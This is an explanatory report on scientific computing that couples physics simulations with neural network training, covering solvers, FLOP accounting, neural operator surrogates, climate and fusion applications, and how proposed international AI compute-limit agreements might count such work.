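# Scientific computing that mixes simulation with neural network training, and how an AI agreement could count it

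## Simulation, training and the limits that would separate them

A scientific simulation is a program that uses the known equations of a physical system, such as air flowing over a wing, to compute step by step how the system changes. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from data, through a procedure called training that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Supercomputer users now often combine the two in a coupled workflow, in which the simulation and the network exchange data as they run. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train AI models. Under such an agreement, somebody would have to decide which part of a coupled workflow is training.

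*Diff-NekRS* (Jung, Balin and colleagues, 2026) describes a computation on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It placed a small neural network inside NekRS, a program that simulates fluid flow. The combined program advanced the fluid by up to 50 steps, with the network adding a correcting force at each step. The program then measured the error against a more detailed simulation, worked backward through the same steps to find how each of the network's internal numbers had contributed to it, and adjusted those numbers. The adjusting took between 0.4 and 6 percent of the time. An AI agreement would need to specify whether this computation counts as AI training.

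Part of this run is clearly training. The fluid simulation is harder to classify because it serves only to train the network here, but the same program on the same chips also does ordinary fluid dynamics.

### One time step of a solver

Specialists call a program like NekRS a solver. It keeps a velocity and a pressure at every point of a mesh. In the smaller of Jung and colleagues' two tests, flow past a cylinder, the mesh has 3,132 elements and about 85,000 points. The solver works from the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid:

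∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation describes how the velocity at each point changes as the fluid carries its own motion along and as pressure, viscosity and the outside force act on it. The second requires that fluid neither pile up nor thin out anywhere.

At each time step, the solver evaluates the terms for motion, viscosity and force from the current velocities and uses them to calculate provisional new velocities. It then solves a large system of linear equations for the pressure that makes the second equation hold, corrects the velocities to match, and reimposes the boundary conditions, such as zero velocity on the cylinder's surface. The next step starts from the result.

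The solver does not learn as it runs, and it applies the same equations at step one thousand as at step one. The amount of arithmetic is still hard to predict, because the solver refines its solution to the pressure equations in rounds and stops when the remaining error is small enough (a relative error of 10⁻¹⁰ in Jung and colleagues' scaling tests). A difficult flow can need many more rounds than an easy one.

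### Inference, training and the 6-FLOP rule

A dense neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The network in the cylinder test is tiny, with 149,046 parameters. Its input is 270 numbers, which are the velocities in one mesh element and its neighbours. These pass through two layers of 256 units each, and the output is 54 numbers, which give the correcting force.

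Inference means using a network with its parameters fixed. For instance, *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) uses a trained network to replace one compute-intensive calculation in a simulation of thin gases. The network runs inside the loop that moves the gas particles, and its parameters do not change.

Training is a cycle built around the same arithmetic. Balin and Lusch (2025), in *Coupling Simulations with AI*, use a simple teaching case: a solver advances waves on a square grid, and each pair of successive wave fields becomes one example. The network has to produce the later field from the earlier one. The cycle goes like this:

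1. Forward pass: the network computes its output for an example, exactly as in inference.
2. Loss: a formula, commonly the mean squared difference, turns the gap between that output and the solver's answer into a single number.
3. Backward pass: the chain rule of calculus, applied from the loss back through the layers, gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.
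4. Parameter update: every parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

In Jung and colleagues' run, the backward pass must also go through the solver, because the error at step 50 depends on the force the network added at step 1. They hand-wrote the code that propagates the gradient back through a NekRS time step.

The cost of the cycle follows from the size of the network. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each weight multiplies one incoming number and the layer adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. In the backward pass each layer does two calculations of that size. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's input, so that the previous layer can continue the chain, and the other finds how the loss depends on the layer's own weights. That makes 4 FLOP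 more. The parameter update costs a handful of operations per weight, but it happens only once for a whole batch of examples, so estimates usually ignore it. For a network with N parameters and D data elements (for a language model these are tokens, or fragments of words), the total is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

In the cylinder test, one mesh element at one time step is one data element, so the network arithmetic for a single time step takes 6 × 149,046 × 3,132, or about 2.8 billion FLOP. The longest training made 300 updates from four 50-step runs each, which is 60,000 time steps and about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A modern GPU at full speed does that much in a few seconds. Yet Jung and colleagues' timings imply roughly 20 seconds for each 50-step run on one of Aurora's nodes, or about seven hours for the whole training. Nearly all of the extra time went to the solver, the reverse sweep through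 it, and overhead. The seven hours exclude the detailed simulation that supplied the right answers. The amount of computation counted as "training" for this run could therefore be very small or thousands of times larger, depending on what the count includes.

The factor of 6 holds only where each weight acts once on each data element. Many networks for physical fields are convolutional: they apply the same few weights at every point of a grid, so each use has to be counted separately. The factor falls when developers freeze part of a network. In an exercise from *Coupled Simulation and AI Workflows for Science* (Balin and Simpson, 2026), students take a chemistry network with about 50 million parameters, freeze its body and train only a small new final layer. The frozen part needs only a forward pass, so it takes 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.

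### Jobs, job steps and shared GPUs

A national laboratory's supercomputer has many users, so each must request a number of nodes (a node is one of the machine's many computers, with several processors of its own) for a length of time. A program called the scheduler, usually Slurm or PBS, queues the request and later allocates the nodes. This allocation is called a job. Inside the job, a script launches one or more programs, with each launch known in Slurm as a job step. One job may consist of a single solver running for twelve hours. Another may run a solver and a training program side by side, or launch hundreds of short programs in turn. Balin and Simpson include among their design questions for newcomers whether a workflow fits in a single job or needs many.

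Simulation and training can run on the same processors. GPUs, or graphics processing units, contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. A solver applies one formula at every mesh point, and a network layer multiplies a table of weights by a table of inputs, so both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. The main difference is precision. Solvers usually use 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over many steps, while networks can use 32 bits or fewer. Jung and colleagues' program uses 64-bit numbers for the fluid and 32-bit numbers for the network.

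Balin and Simpson describe two ways of sharing the hardware. With space division, the solver and the network run at the same time on different GPUs and exchange data. With time division, they take turns on the same GPUs, sometimes inside the same process. The cylinder run uses time division. The scheduler records it as a single program, so no one can tell from the log where fluid dynamics stops and learning starts.

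### Where the network sits

Researchers couple networks to simulations mainly because networks are cheap to run once somebody has trained them. In Balin and Simpson's exercise, which searches for molecules with a high ionization energy, the network is more than 10,000 times faster than the simulation that it stands in for. What the network does for the simulation varies a good deal, and the usual map of the possibilities comes from Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues (2024), in *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance*. (HPC is high-performance computing, the trade's name for work on supercomputers.) They distinguish three placements:

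- Inside the simulation ("AI-in-HPC"): the network replaces one component of the solver, or even the whole of it.
- Outside it ("AI-out-HPC"): the network controls the course of the work from without, for example by choosing which simulation to run next.
- Alongside it ("AI-about-HPC"): analysis or training programs run at the same time as the simulation and use its output.

One workflow can use all three, and Brewer and colleagues expect this to become more common. From a survey of large workflows they also draw six "execution motifs", recurring patterns in how data and control pass between the parts:

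- Steering: a network watches a group of simulations, stops the unpromising ones and starts others.
- Multistage pipeline: a network filters the candidates that go on to the next stage.
- Inverse design: the workflow searches backward from an observed or desired result to the inputs that would produce it.
- Digital replica: a fast model of a device or simulation runs beside the original, and the two correct each other.
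- Distributed models: simulations, instruments and networks at several sites work together over long-distance links.
- Adaptive training: simulations supply examples for training a network, and the workflow steers them toward the examples it lacks.

Brewer and colleagues built this scheme for people who want workflows to run fast. It sorts workflows by position and flow of control, and it does not separate training from other work, which was never its purpose. The gas network and the cylinder network both sit inside a solver, but only the cylinder network changes during the run. In the steering pattern, developers normally train the network beforehand, so the workflow itself contains only inference. Inverse design and digital replicas may or may not include retraining. Even adaptive training, where the whole purpose is to make a better network, ranges in Brewer and colleagues' examples from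 small stand-ins for fusion simulations to the distributed training of large language models.

### Why proposed agreements count FLOP

That last example is the kind of training that the proposed agreements address. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one of the most detailed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability until it is safe to do so. They attribute AI progress to the large-scale use of specialized chips and to better algorithms, so their draft caps the total FLOP of a training run and restricts certain research. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set numerical limits on computing, with outright bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest of these thresholds is billions of times larger than the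 cylinder network's 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The case for counting FLOP is mostly practical. Methods for measuring training compute exist, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and those who run or monitor a computing facility may be able to check it from outside, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out. Tests for dangerous abilities have neither of the last two advantages, since they need a finished model, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that they can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Scher and colleagues stress the hardware. Advanced AI training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and governments can find such chips, track them and watch how their owners use them. (A related measure, FLOP per second or FLOP/s, describes how fast a machine is, and some of the drafts cap that too.)

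FLOP is a poor measure of danger, though, and even people who favour limits concede much of this. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to gain abilities with less training compute: a developer can use more compute when running the model, copy abilities from an existing model at a fraction of the cost, or fine-tune one with typically less than 1 percent of the original compute. The California report notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and supports using compute at most as a first filter for deciding who to examine more closely. This matters for science because a bare threshold treats a flow model and a language model trained with the same FLOP alike, though hardly anyone fears the flow model.

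The word "frontier" has three meanings in this debate. In policy writing, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and this report uses the phrase that way unless it says otherwise. Some scientific papers use the same phrase for large models of a single field. Frontier, with a capital, is a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Physicists have used it to train neural networks on plasma simulations while the simulations ran.

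A FLOP limit on training also requires a way to distinguish training from other computation. In Scher and colleagues' scheme, the first step in monitoring chips is to establish whether they are running existing AI models or training new ones. Scientific computers have a third use, simulation, and in a run like the one on Aurora, a single program does both simulation and training.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the computing used to train AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the first binding international AI treaty, sets no such limit, and according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for general use. The United Nations has so far produced recommendations, resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according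 to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026). When the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

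## Surrogates and neural operators trained on stored simulation data

The simplest way to combine simulation and learning is to do one after the other. Researchers run a solver many times with different inputs and store the results. They then train a network, called a surrogate, on those results and use it in place of the solver, sometimes inside a larger simulation code. The survey by Brewer and colleagues covers simulation and learning that run at the same time and mostly leaves out such offline training, though its adaptive-training pattern allows networks that learn from earlier simulation results.

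Simulation and training are separate jobs here, often run on different machines, so they are easy to tell apart. Working out how much computing went into the model is harder, because producing the data can take far more computing than training does, and many models can be trained on the same data.

### The Fourier neural operator

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and returns a fixed number of outputs. A physical field has a value at every point in space, and the length of the list that represents it depends on the mesh, so a network built for 256 mesh points usually needs changes before it works on 8,192. A neural operator avoids this problem because its parameters are not tied to particular mesh points. It approximates the mapping from an input function a, such as the flow now, to an output function u, such as the flow one second later. The stored pairs of a and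 u are its training examples.

Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, introduced the best-known design. It relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A small network first expands the input at each point into several numbers, called channels. A stack of layers then processes the channels, and another small network turns the result into the output. Each layer computes

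v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹( R · F v )(x) )

where v is the function that enters the layer and x is a position. The steps are:

1. The Fourier transform F turns each channel of v into a list of wave amplitudes.
2. The layer keeps a limited number of the lowest frequencies and drops the rest. At each frequency it keeps, it multiplies the amplitudes by a table of learned weights, which mixes the channels. R stands for all these tables together.
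3. The inverse transform F⁻¹ turns the result back into a function of position.
4. A second learned table, W, mixes the channels at each point separately, and the layer adds this local term to the result.
5. A simple nonlinear function σ acts on every value, for example by setting negative numbers to zero.

Working with frequencies lets a network connect distant points directly, because each wave stretches across the whole domain and a change to its amplitude affects every point at once. A convolutional network passes information only between nearby points in each layer, so it needs many layers to connect distant ones. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review of the field, adds that using frequencies reduces computation. Combining every point directly with every other takes on the order of N² operations for N points, while the fast Fourier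 transform needs only about N log N.

Dropping the high frequencies does little harm, even though one would expect it to blur sharp features. In one of Li and colleagues' flow problems, cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies produces an error of about 2 percent, yet a network that keeps only 12 gets within 1 percent. Explanations differ. *Artificial intelligence for partial differential equations in computational mechanics* (2024) attributes this to the local term W, which lets fine detail bypass the cut, while Li and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinear function and the final small network.

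### DeepONet

The other standard design is DeepONet, which Lu Lu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses two networks. The branch network reads the input function at m fixed points, x₁ to x_m, and produces p numbers. The trunk network reads the position y at which somebody wants the answer and also produces p numbers. The output is the sum of their products:

G(a)(y) ≈ b₁(a) t₁(y) + b₂(a) t₂(y) + … + b_p(a) t_p(y)

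Here b₁(a) to b_p(a) are the branch outputs and t₁(y) to t_p(y) are the trunk outputs. In effect, the trunk learns p standard shapes, and the branch sets how much of each to mix in for a given input. The network can give an answer at any position y, but the basic design requires every input to be sampled at the same m points.

### A small example

Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional relative of the Navier–Stokes equations, without the pressure:

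∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The velocity u carries itself along the line, and the viscosity ν, here 0.1, smooths it. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the velocity at time 1 from the velocity at time 0. They drew random starting profiles, solved the equation for each on a grid of 8,192 points, and used 1,000 of the solutions for training and 200 for testing. At 32-bit precision, these 1,200 pairs of inputs and outputs would fill less than 80 megabytes.

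Their network has four layers, 64 channels and 16 frequencies. In each layer, R holds 16 tables of 64 × 64 complex numbers, or 131,072 real numbers, and W holds 4,096. The four layers have about 541,000 parameters in total, and the small networks at either end add little.

The rule of 6 × N × D FLOP gives a poor estimate of this network's training compute. R holds 97 percent of the parameters in the layers, but each is used only once per example, at its own frequency, while W is applied at all 8,192 points. In one forward pass through a layer, R takes about half a million FLOP, W takes 67 million, and the transforms take roughly as much as W. Li and colleagues went through the training set 500 times, for a total of about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The rule gives 1.6 × 10¹² if D counts examples, which is about 600 times too low, and 1.3 × 10¹⁶ if D counts grid points, which is 13 times too high.

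The error on the test profiles was 1.4 percent on the full grid and 1.5 percent for a network trained with only 256 points. A convolutional network's error rose from 9.6 percent on the coarse grid to 32 percent on the fine one. In a separate test on two-dimensional flow, Li and colleagues trained a Fourier operator on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it unchanged on a 256 × 256 grid.

In *Neural Operator* (2021), DeepONet had errors of 5.7 to 8.6 percent on the same Burgers problem, while an improved Fourier operator reached 0.07 percent. The Fourier operator's developers ran that comparison. DeepONet does better with more tuning, and a version of it that first compresses its data reached 1.9 percent.

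### How much faster surrogates are

Li and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 1,000 times. In their main demonstration, they worked out the starting state of a two-dimensional flow from sparse later measurements, which takes 30,000 runs of the flow model. The network needed 0.005 seconds per run and the solver 2.2 seconds, so the task took 2.5 minutes instead of more than 18 hours. But generating the data and training the network had taken 12 hours.

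Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, write this bookkeeping as a formula. Over its lifetime, a surrogate costs

C_data + C_train + N_q × C_infer

where N_q is the number of times anyone uses it and C_infer the cost of one use. The solver costs N_q × C_solver. With Li and colleagues' timings, the surrogate breaks even after about 19,700 uses. If the solver has to produce N new training examples at the desired accuracy, C_data alone is about N solver runs, so a surrogate can't pay for itself in fewer than N uses.

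Many published speed-ups also come from comparisons with weak solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76, the comparison was unfair because the solver ran at a much higher accuracy than the network, which made the solver slower, or because the solver was a slow choice for the problem, or both.

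McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers, and the solver outperformed the surrogate in seven. Li and colleagues' thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold, and a DeepONet result went from 24 times faster than the solver to 10 times slower. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where very good solvers exist, so they don't show how often surrogates do worse in general. The search also ended in April 2023 and left out weather, climate and many other fields. Still, the 60 unfair comparisons are reason enough to distrust a reported speed-up without accuracy figures for both the surrogate and the solver.

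Huang and Stuart's comparison is more recent and more careful. They compared one family of Fourier-type operators with solvers suited to three problems, but did not count the computation needed for data and training, an omission that favours the networks. At low to moderate accuracy, the networks took less time on all three problems. At high accuracy, the solvers did better on all three because the networks could not get their errors low enough.

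- Flow through porous rock: the network performed far more arithmetic than the solver for the same error. It was still slightly faster on a CPU and about ten times faster again on a GPU, but the solver had only a single CPU core.
- Two-dimensional turbulent flow: the network had no clear advantage in arithmetic. It ran about ten times faster because one pass replaces many time steps that the solver must take in order.
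- Air pressure on the surface of a car: the network's error was 12 to 13.5 percent. The solver needed 31 minutes on 256 CPU cores to reach 12 percent, averaged over six cars. Here the network did save arithmetic compared with the solver's finest mesh, since it skips the air around the car and computes only the surface.

So a surrogate can save time while using more FLOP than the simulation it replaces. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) compares neural operators with another kind of surrogate, polynomial expansions, an older method that also fits its coefficients to solver runs. A rule about neural networks would not cover a polynomial surrogate, even one fitted to the same simulations as a network.

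### What the data costs

More data reduces the error, but slowly. In the porous-rock problem, Huang and Stuart increased the training set from 1,000 simulations to 8,000, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.49 percent. Their fitted curve implies that halving the error takes ten times as many simulations. For the cars, they used 4,000 simulations from a public dataset. One of their own reference runs took about 460 core-hours (one core-hour is one CPU core working for an hour). If the runs in the dataset took about the same, the 4,000 simulations represent some 1.8 million core-hours of computing that Huang and Stuart did not have to do themselves.

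A much larger example comes from chemistry. Density functional theory, or DFT, calculates the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from the distribution of their electrons. It serves as the solver here, though it treats one arrangement of atoms at a time and does not step through time. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. These took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 47 per calculation. Nearly all ran on otherwise idle servers in Meta's private cloud.

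*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of surrogates for DFT trained on OMol25 and four other datasets. The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters, of which about 50 million are active for any one structure. The computation DFT needs grows with the cube of the number of atoms, while the surrogate's grows only in proportion to it, so a calculation that takes hours with DFT can take less than a second with the surrogate. Levine and colleagues measured an average energy error of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole for UMA-M on molecules with compositions absent from its training data, compared with the error of about 1 that chemists generally want. The model does much worse on some tasks, such as comparing states with different electron spin, where its error is 7.7.

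Two details of UMA-M matter for counting. Wood and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about 270 FLOP per parameter per atom, compared with 6 per token for a language model, because each parameter acts on the links between an atom and some 30 neighbours. Using 6 would underestimate the arithmetic by a factor of 45. The finished model also runs backward passes during ordinary inference, when no parameter changes, because it uses them to compute forces, which are the rates at which energy changes with an atom's position.

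UMA-M was trained on 128 GPUs for 14 days and then on 256 GPUs for another 14, a total of about 129,000 GPU-hours. Comparing this with OMol25's core-hours requires a common unit, and neither Levine and colleagues nor Wood and colleagues give a conversion. The table shows the results of several possible conversions, and its last three rows depend on assumed values.

| Unit | OMol25 calculations | UMA-M training | Ratio |
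|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of one core or one GPU | 6.6 billion | 129,000 | 51,000 |
| Electricity, at 5 watts per core and 1 kilowatt per GPU | 33 GWh | 0.13 GWh | 250 |
| FLOP performed, at 10 billion per second per core | 2.4 × 10²³ | at most about 10²² | at least 24 |
| FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed | 9.5 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2 |

The first row makes the training look too small, because a GPU can do the work of many CPU cores. The last row assumes 40 billion FLOP per second for a CPU core and 10¹⁵ for a GPU, and it treats a 64-bit operation in chemistry as equal to a 16-bit operation in a network. It also counts a lot of unused GPU capacity as training.

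The third row is the closest to what the proposed agreements would limit. Its training figure is a high estimate. Wood and colleagues give 10²² FLOP as the order of magnitude of their pretraining budget, which they used to size their largest model, but their formula gives only about 1.2 × 10²¹ for pretraining UMA-M. Fine-tuning added an unreported amount. The data figure is less certain than the training figure because the servers were of mixed types and DFT programs often run far below a processor's top speed. If the true rate per core was three times lower or higher than assumed, generating the data took between 8 × 10²² and 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 to 70 times the high training estimate. Data generation probably took tens of times more compute than training, but the estimates are too rough to support a more exact number. The comparison also leaves out the other four datasets.

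The lowest ban threshold among the drafts described earlier is 10²⁴ FLOP. UMA-M's training used at most about a hundredth of that. If a treaty counted data generation as training, generating the OMol25 dataset alone would bring the model's total to roughly a quarter of the threshold, and possibly to more than half.

### Data with no single owner

Counting OMol25 toward UMA-M would be odd in any case, because the dataset was meant for wider use. Levine and colleagues released it under a licence that lets anyone use it, and they trained several other networks on it themselves. *Zatom-2* (2026) uses OMol25 and a similar dataset of materials to train a model that generates new structures. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses 50,000 OMol25 structures to compare how existing models represent molecules, without any new training on them.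 Chemists can also look up the energies and electron densities in the dataset directly.

Huang and Stuart note that existing or shared data changes how much computation a surrogate requires, but they do not say how to divide the computation that produced the data among the models trained on it, and every obvious method has a drawback. Counting the full 6.6 billion core-hours toward each model counts the same calculations repeatedly. Counting them only toward the first model makes every later one appear to use little computation, and a developer could exploit this by letting somebody else train a small model first. An equal split changes each model's total whenever another group downloads the data, so a model that was under a limit when its developers trained it would have a different count a year later.

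Splitting the compute by the amount of data used is more stable, and it would be fairly easy for OMol25. Levine and colleagues offer a subset of 4 million structures for experiments that need less compute. If every calculation counts equally, the subset accounts for about 190 million core-hours. But calculations on large molecules take far more compute than those on small ones, so an accurate split would need a record of how long each one took. Splitting by data used would still count the same 190 million core-hours for every group that used the subset.

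Counting is also difficult because the calculations can run before anyone knows which models will use them. Wood and colleagues started training their first models when about 70 percent of OMol25 was ready, so the link between the calculations and those models was clear at the time. But other groups later used the data without having helped produce it, and Meta could not have listed the models that would eventually use the data when it ran the calculations. The calculations also ran on ordinary CPUs, so monitoring only specialized AI chips, the focus of Scher and colleagues' draft, would have missed them.

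## Neural networks inside climate and fusion codes

Climate and fusion researchers often use a neural network surrogate to replace a single routine inside a solver, usually a slow or poorly understood one, and keep the rest. If they trained the network beforehand on stored data, the combined code does only inference. They can also train the network inside the solver, as Jung and colleagues did, so that its weights change during the run. The two kinds of run can look the same to an outside observer.

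### A network in place of the cloud scheme

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns tens of kilometres across or more. Most clouds are far smaller, so the solver's equations can't represent them directly. The model instead uses a parameterization, a routine that estimates how clouds and other small-scale processes change each column.

In one American climate model, E3SM-MMF, this routine is a small, detailed cloud simulation that runs inside every column, which makes the model very slow. ClimSim is a public dataset of these simulations' inputs and outputs, meant for training networks to replace them. In 2024, about 700 teams competed to build such networks for prizes totalling $50,000. Lin, Hu and colleagues then put networks based on five winning designs and one older design into the climate model (*Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, 2025).

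Their version of the model divides the globe into only 384 columns, each with 60 levels. For each column, the network takes in 557 numbers, made up of nine vertical profiles (temperature, humidity, winds, cloud, some gases) and 17 single values such as surface pressure and incoming sunlight. It returns 308 numbers, most of which are the rates at which temperature, water vapour, cloud and wind should change at each level. The rest are rain, snow and radiation at the surface.

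The model advances 20 minutes per step and evaluates the network once per column at each step, or about 10 million times per simulated year. Training went through 70 million examples 12 times, and processing an example once in training takes about three times the arithmetic of an evaluation (6 FLOP per weight instead of 2). A coupled run would therefore have to cover about 250 simulated years before inference used as much network arithmetic as training.

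Most climate models are written in Fortran, while researchers usually build networks with Python libraries such as PyTorch. Lin and colleagues connect the two with FTorch, a library that lets a Fortran program load a trained PyTorch network and run it, on a GPU if there is one. At each step the Fortran code passes the column's values to the network as an array, receives the rates of change, and applies them as it would the output of any other routine. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes ClimSim-Online, a packaged version of the climate model in which outsiders can test their own networks this way.

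In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used FTorch to run a neural network inside the climate model ICON. The network handles cloud microphysics, the formation of droplets, ice, rain and snow. It treats each grid cell separately, with eight inputs (pressure, temperature and the amounts of six forms of water) and seven outputs (the rates of change of temperature and of each form of water). The same compiled program can use either the network or the standard scheme, depending on a setting at the start of the run.

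Sarauer and colleagues trained the network on a simulation with a 5-kilometre grid for use in a model with an 80-kilometre grid. They hoped to improve the model's physics and had not optimized the network for speed. It took 155 times as long as the standard scheme, which consists of simple formulas and lookup tables, and tripled the running time of the whole model.

### Turbulence in fusion plasmas

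A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Small-scale turbulence carries heat and particles out of the plasma, so a simulator of the whole machine has to calculate how fast they leak at each radius and time step. This is usually the slowest part of the simulation.

QLKNN is a family of neural networks trained to reproduce the results of QuaLiKiz, a simplified turbulence code. *Fast modelling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks* (van de Plassche, 2019) describes an early version based on 300 million QuaLiKiz calculations. In two tokamak simulators, this version reproduced the temperature and density profiles of three experiments at JET, a European tokamak, to within about 1 to 15 percent. The simulations ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with QuaLiKiz.

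Ho, Citrin and Bourdelle (2021) extended the network to 15 inputs in *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data*. Covering every combination of just ten values per input would have taken 10¹⁵ runs of QuaLiKiz, so they used combinations that had occurred in JET experiments. One of the same two simulators ran only 60 to 100 times faster with this network, because other parts of the simulator had become the slowest.

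*TORAX* (2024) presents a newer simulator that offers a ten-input QLKNN, with separate networks for three kinds of turbulence. TORAX reads the published weights from a file and runs them with its own inference code. Small changes in the plasma can shift the leak rates so sharply that the solver has trouble converging, so users can smooth the network's output along the radius. TORAX is also differentiable, so it can compute gradients through the whole simulation, including the network. Computing these gradients doesn't change the network's weights, so a TORAX run with the published QLKNN is inference.

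QLKNN can be no more accurate than the simplified code it reproduces. Surrogates trained on full turbulence simulations are still less common, according to *Linear-Stability-Guided Two-Stage Surrogate Model for Nonlinear ITG-TEM Turbulence* (2026). *GKFieldFlow* (2026) presents one that predicts how the turbulence develops and how much heat and how many particles it carries.

### Why accurate networks can make a simulation crash

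Researchers first test a network in isolation by giving it inputs from a stored simulation and comparing its outputs with the stored ones. Every input in this test is correct. In a coupled run, the network's output changes the state of the simulation, and that state becomes the next input. Small errors can gradually push the simulation into conditions absent from the training data, where the network's errors are larger.

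A simple model shows why the isolated test can miss this. Suppose the network adds an error δ at every step, and the coupled system multiplies any existing error by a factor g. After n steps the total error is

δ × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

At 20 minutes per step, 100 days is 7,200 steps. If g is 0.999, the error never exceeds 1,000 δ. If g is 1.001, it reaches about 1.3 million δ. The isolated test measures δ but not g. (Weather is chaotic, so small differences between two forecasts grow in any good model. The harmful errors are in quantities that should stay within bounds, such as the average temperature or the amount of water in a cell.)

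Sarauer and colleagues measured how accurate their networks were on their own and how long coupled runs lasted. They scored accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the network accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

| Training examples | Parameters | R² in isolation | Coupled run stayed stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.69 | 4 months |
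| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.74 | at least 10 years |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.71 | 2 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.68 | 2 months |

Networks with better scores mostly lasted longer, so the isolated test has some value. But the network that lasted five days and the one that lasted ten years differed by only 0.07 in R², and the network that scored 0.71 outlasted one that scored 0.72. In the run that failed after 1.3 years, the polar regions gradually became too cold and the tropics too warm, until the simulation crashed.

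The trained network occasionally removed slightly more water from a cell than the cell contained. Such errors barely affect an average score, but the resulting negative amounts of water crashed the model within days. Setting these amounts to zero let the model run for several years. To reach ten years, Sarauer and colleagues also had to keep the network's rates of change within the range in its training data. These corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points in a step.

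The ten-year simulation was stable but overestimated cloud cover, averaging 68.5 percent, compared with 63.5 percent in observations and 64.4 percent with the standard scheme. This may be partly because the training data covered only 12 days in January.

Lin and colleagues also found that a network's score in isolation did not reliably predict its behavior in the coupled model. They trained 90 networks, combining six designs, five training setups and three random starting points. With the basic setup, five of the six designs ran for five simulated years without drifting. Giving the networks extra inputs, including values from earlier time steps, improved every design's score in isolation. But with these inputs, the design with the best isolated scores crashed within ten simulated days in the coupled model, while the one that had drifted with the basic setup became the best at predicting temperature.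 In two of the setups, one network crashed in the fourth or fifth year, while others that differed only in their random starting point and scored almost the same in isolation kept running.

### Training through the solver

If training the network in isolation can't control how errors grow, an obvious remedy is to train it on the results of many coupled steps. The gradient then has to pass back through the solver at every step.

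A calculation with one number in place of the atmosphere shows how this works. Suppose the solver multiplies a temperature difference x by 0.9 at each step, and a learned correction c is then added:

x_next = 0.9x + c

The starting value is 10, the correct value after three steps is 8.69, and c starts at 0.

1. Forward pass: the three steps give 9, 8.1 and 7.29.
2. Loss: the final error is 7.29 − 8.69 = −1.4, and its square is 1.96.
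3. Backward pass, third step: the loss changes with the final value at a rate of 2 × (−1.4) = −2.8. The correction at this step adds directly to the final value, so its share of the gradient is also −2.8.
4. Backward pass, second step: the solver multiplied this correction by 0.9 before it reached the end, so its share is 0.9 × (−2.8) = −2.52.
5. Backward pass, first step: the solver multiplied this correction by 0.9 twice, so its share is −2.27.
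6. Update: the gradient is the sum of the shares, −7.59. Moving c by 0.05 times that amount in the opposite direction makes it 0.38.

With the new c, the three steps end at 8.32 and the loss is 0.14.

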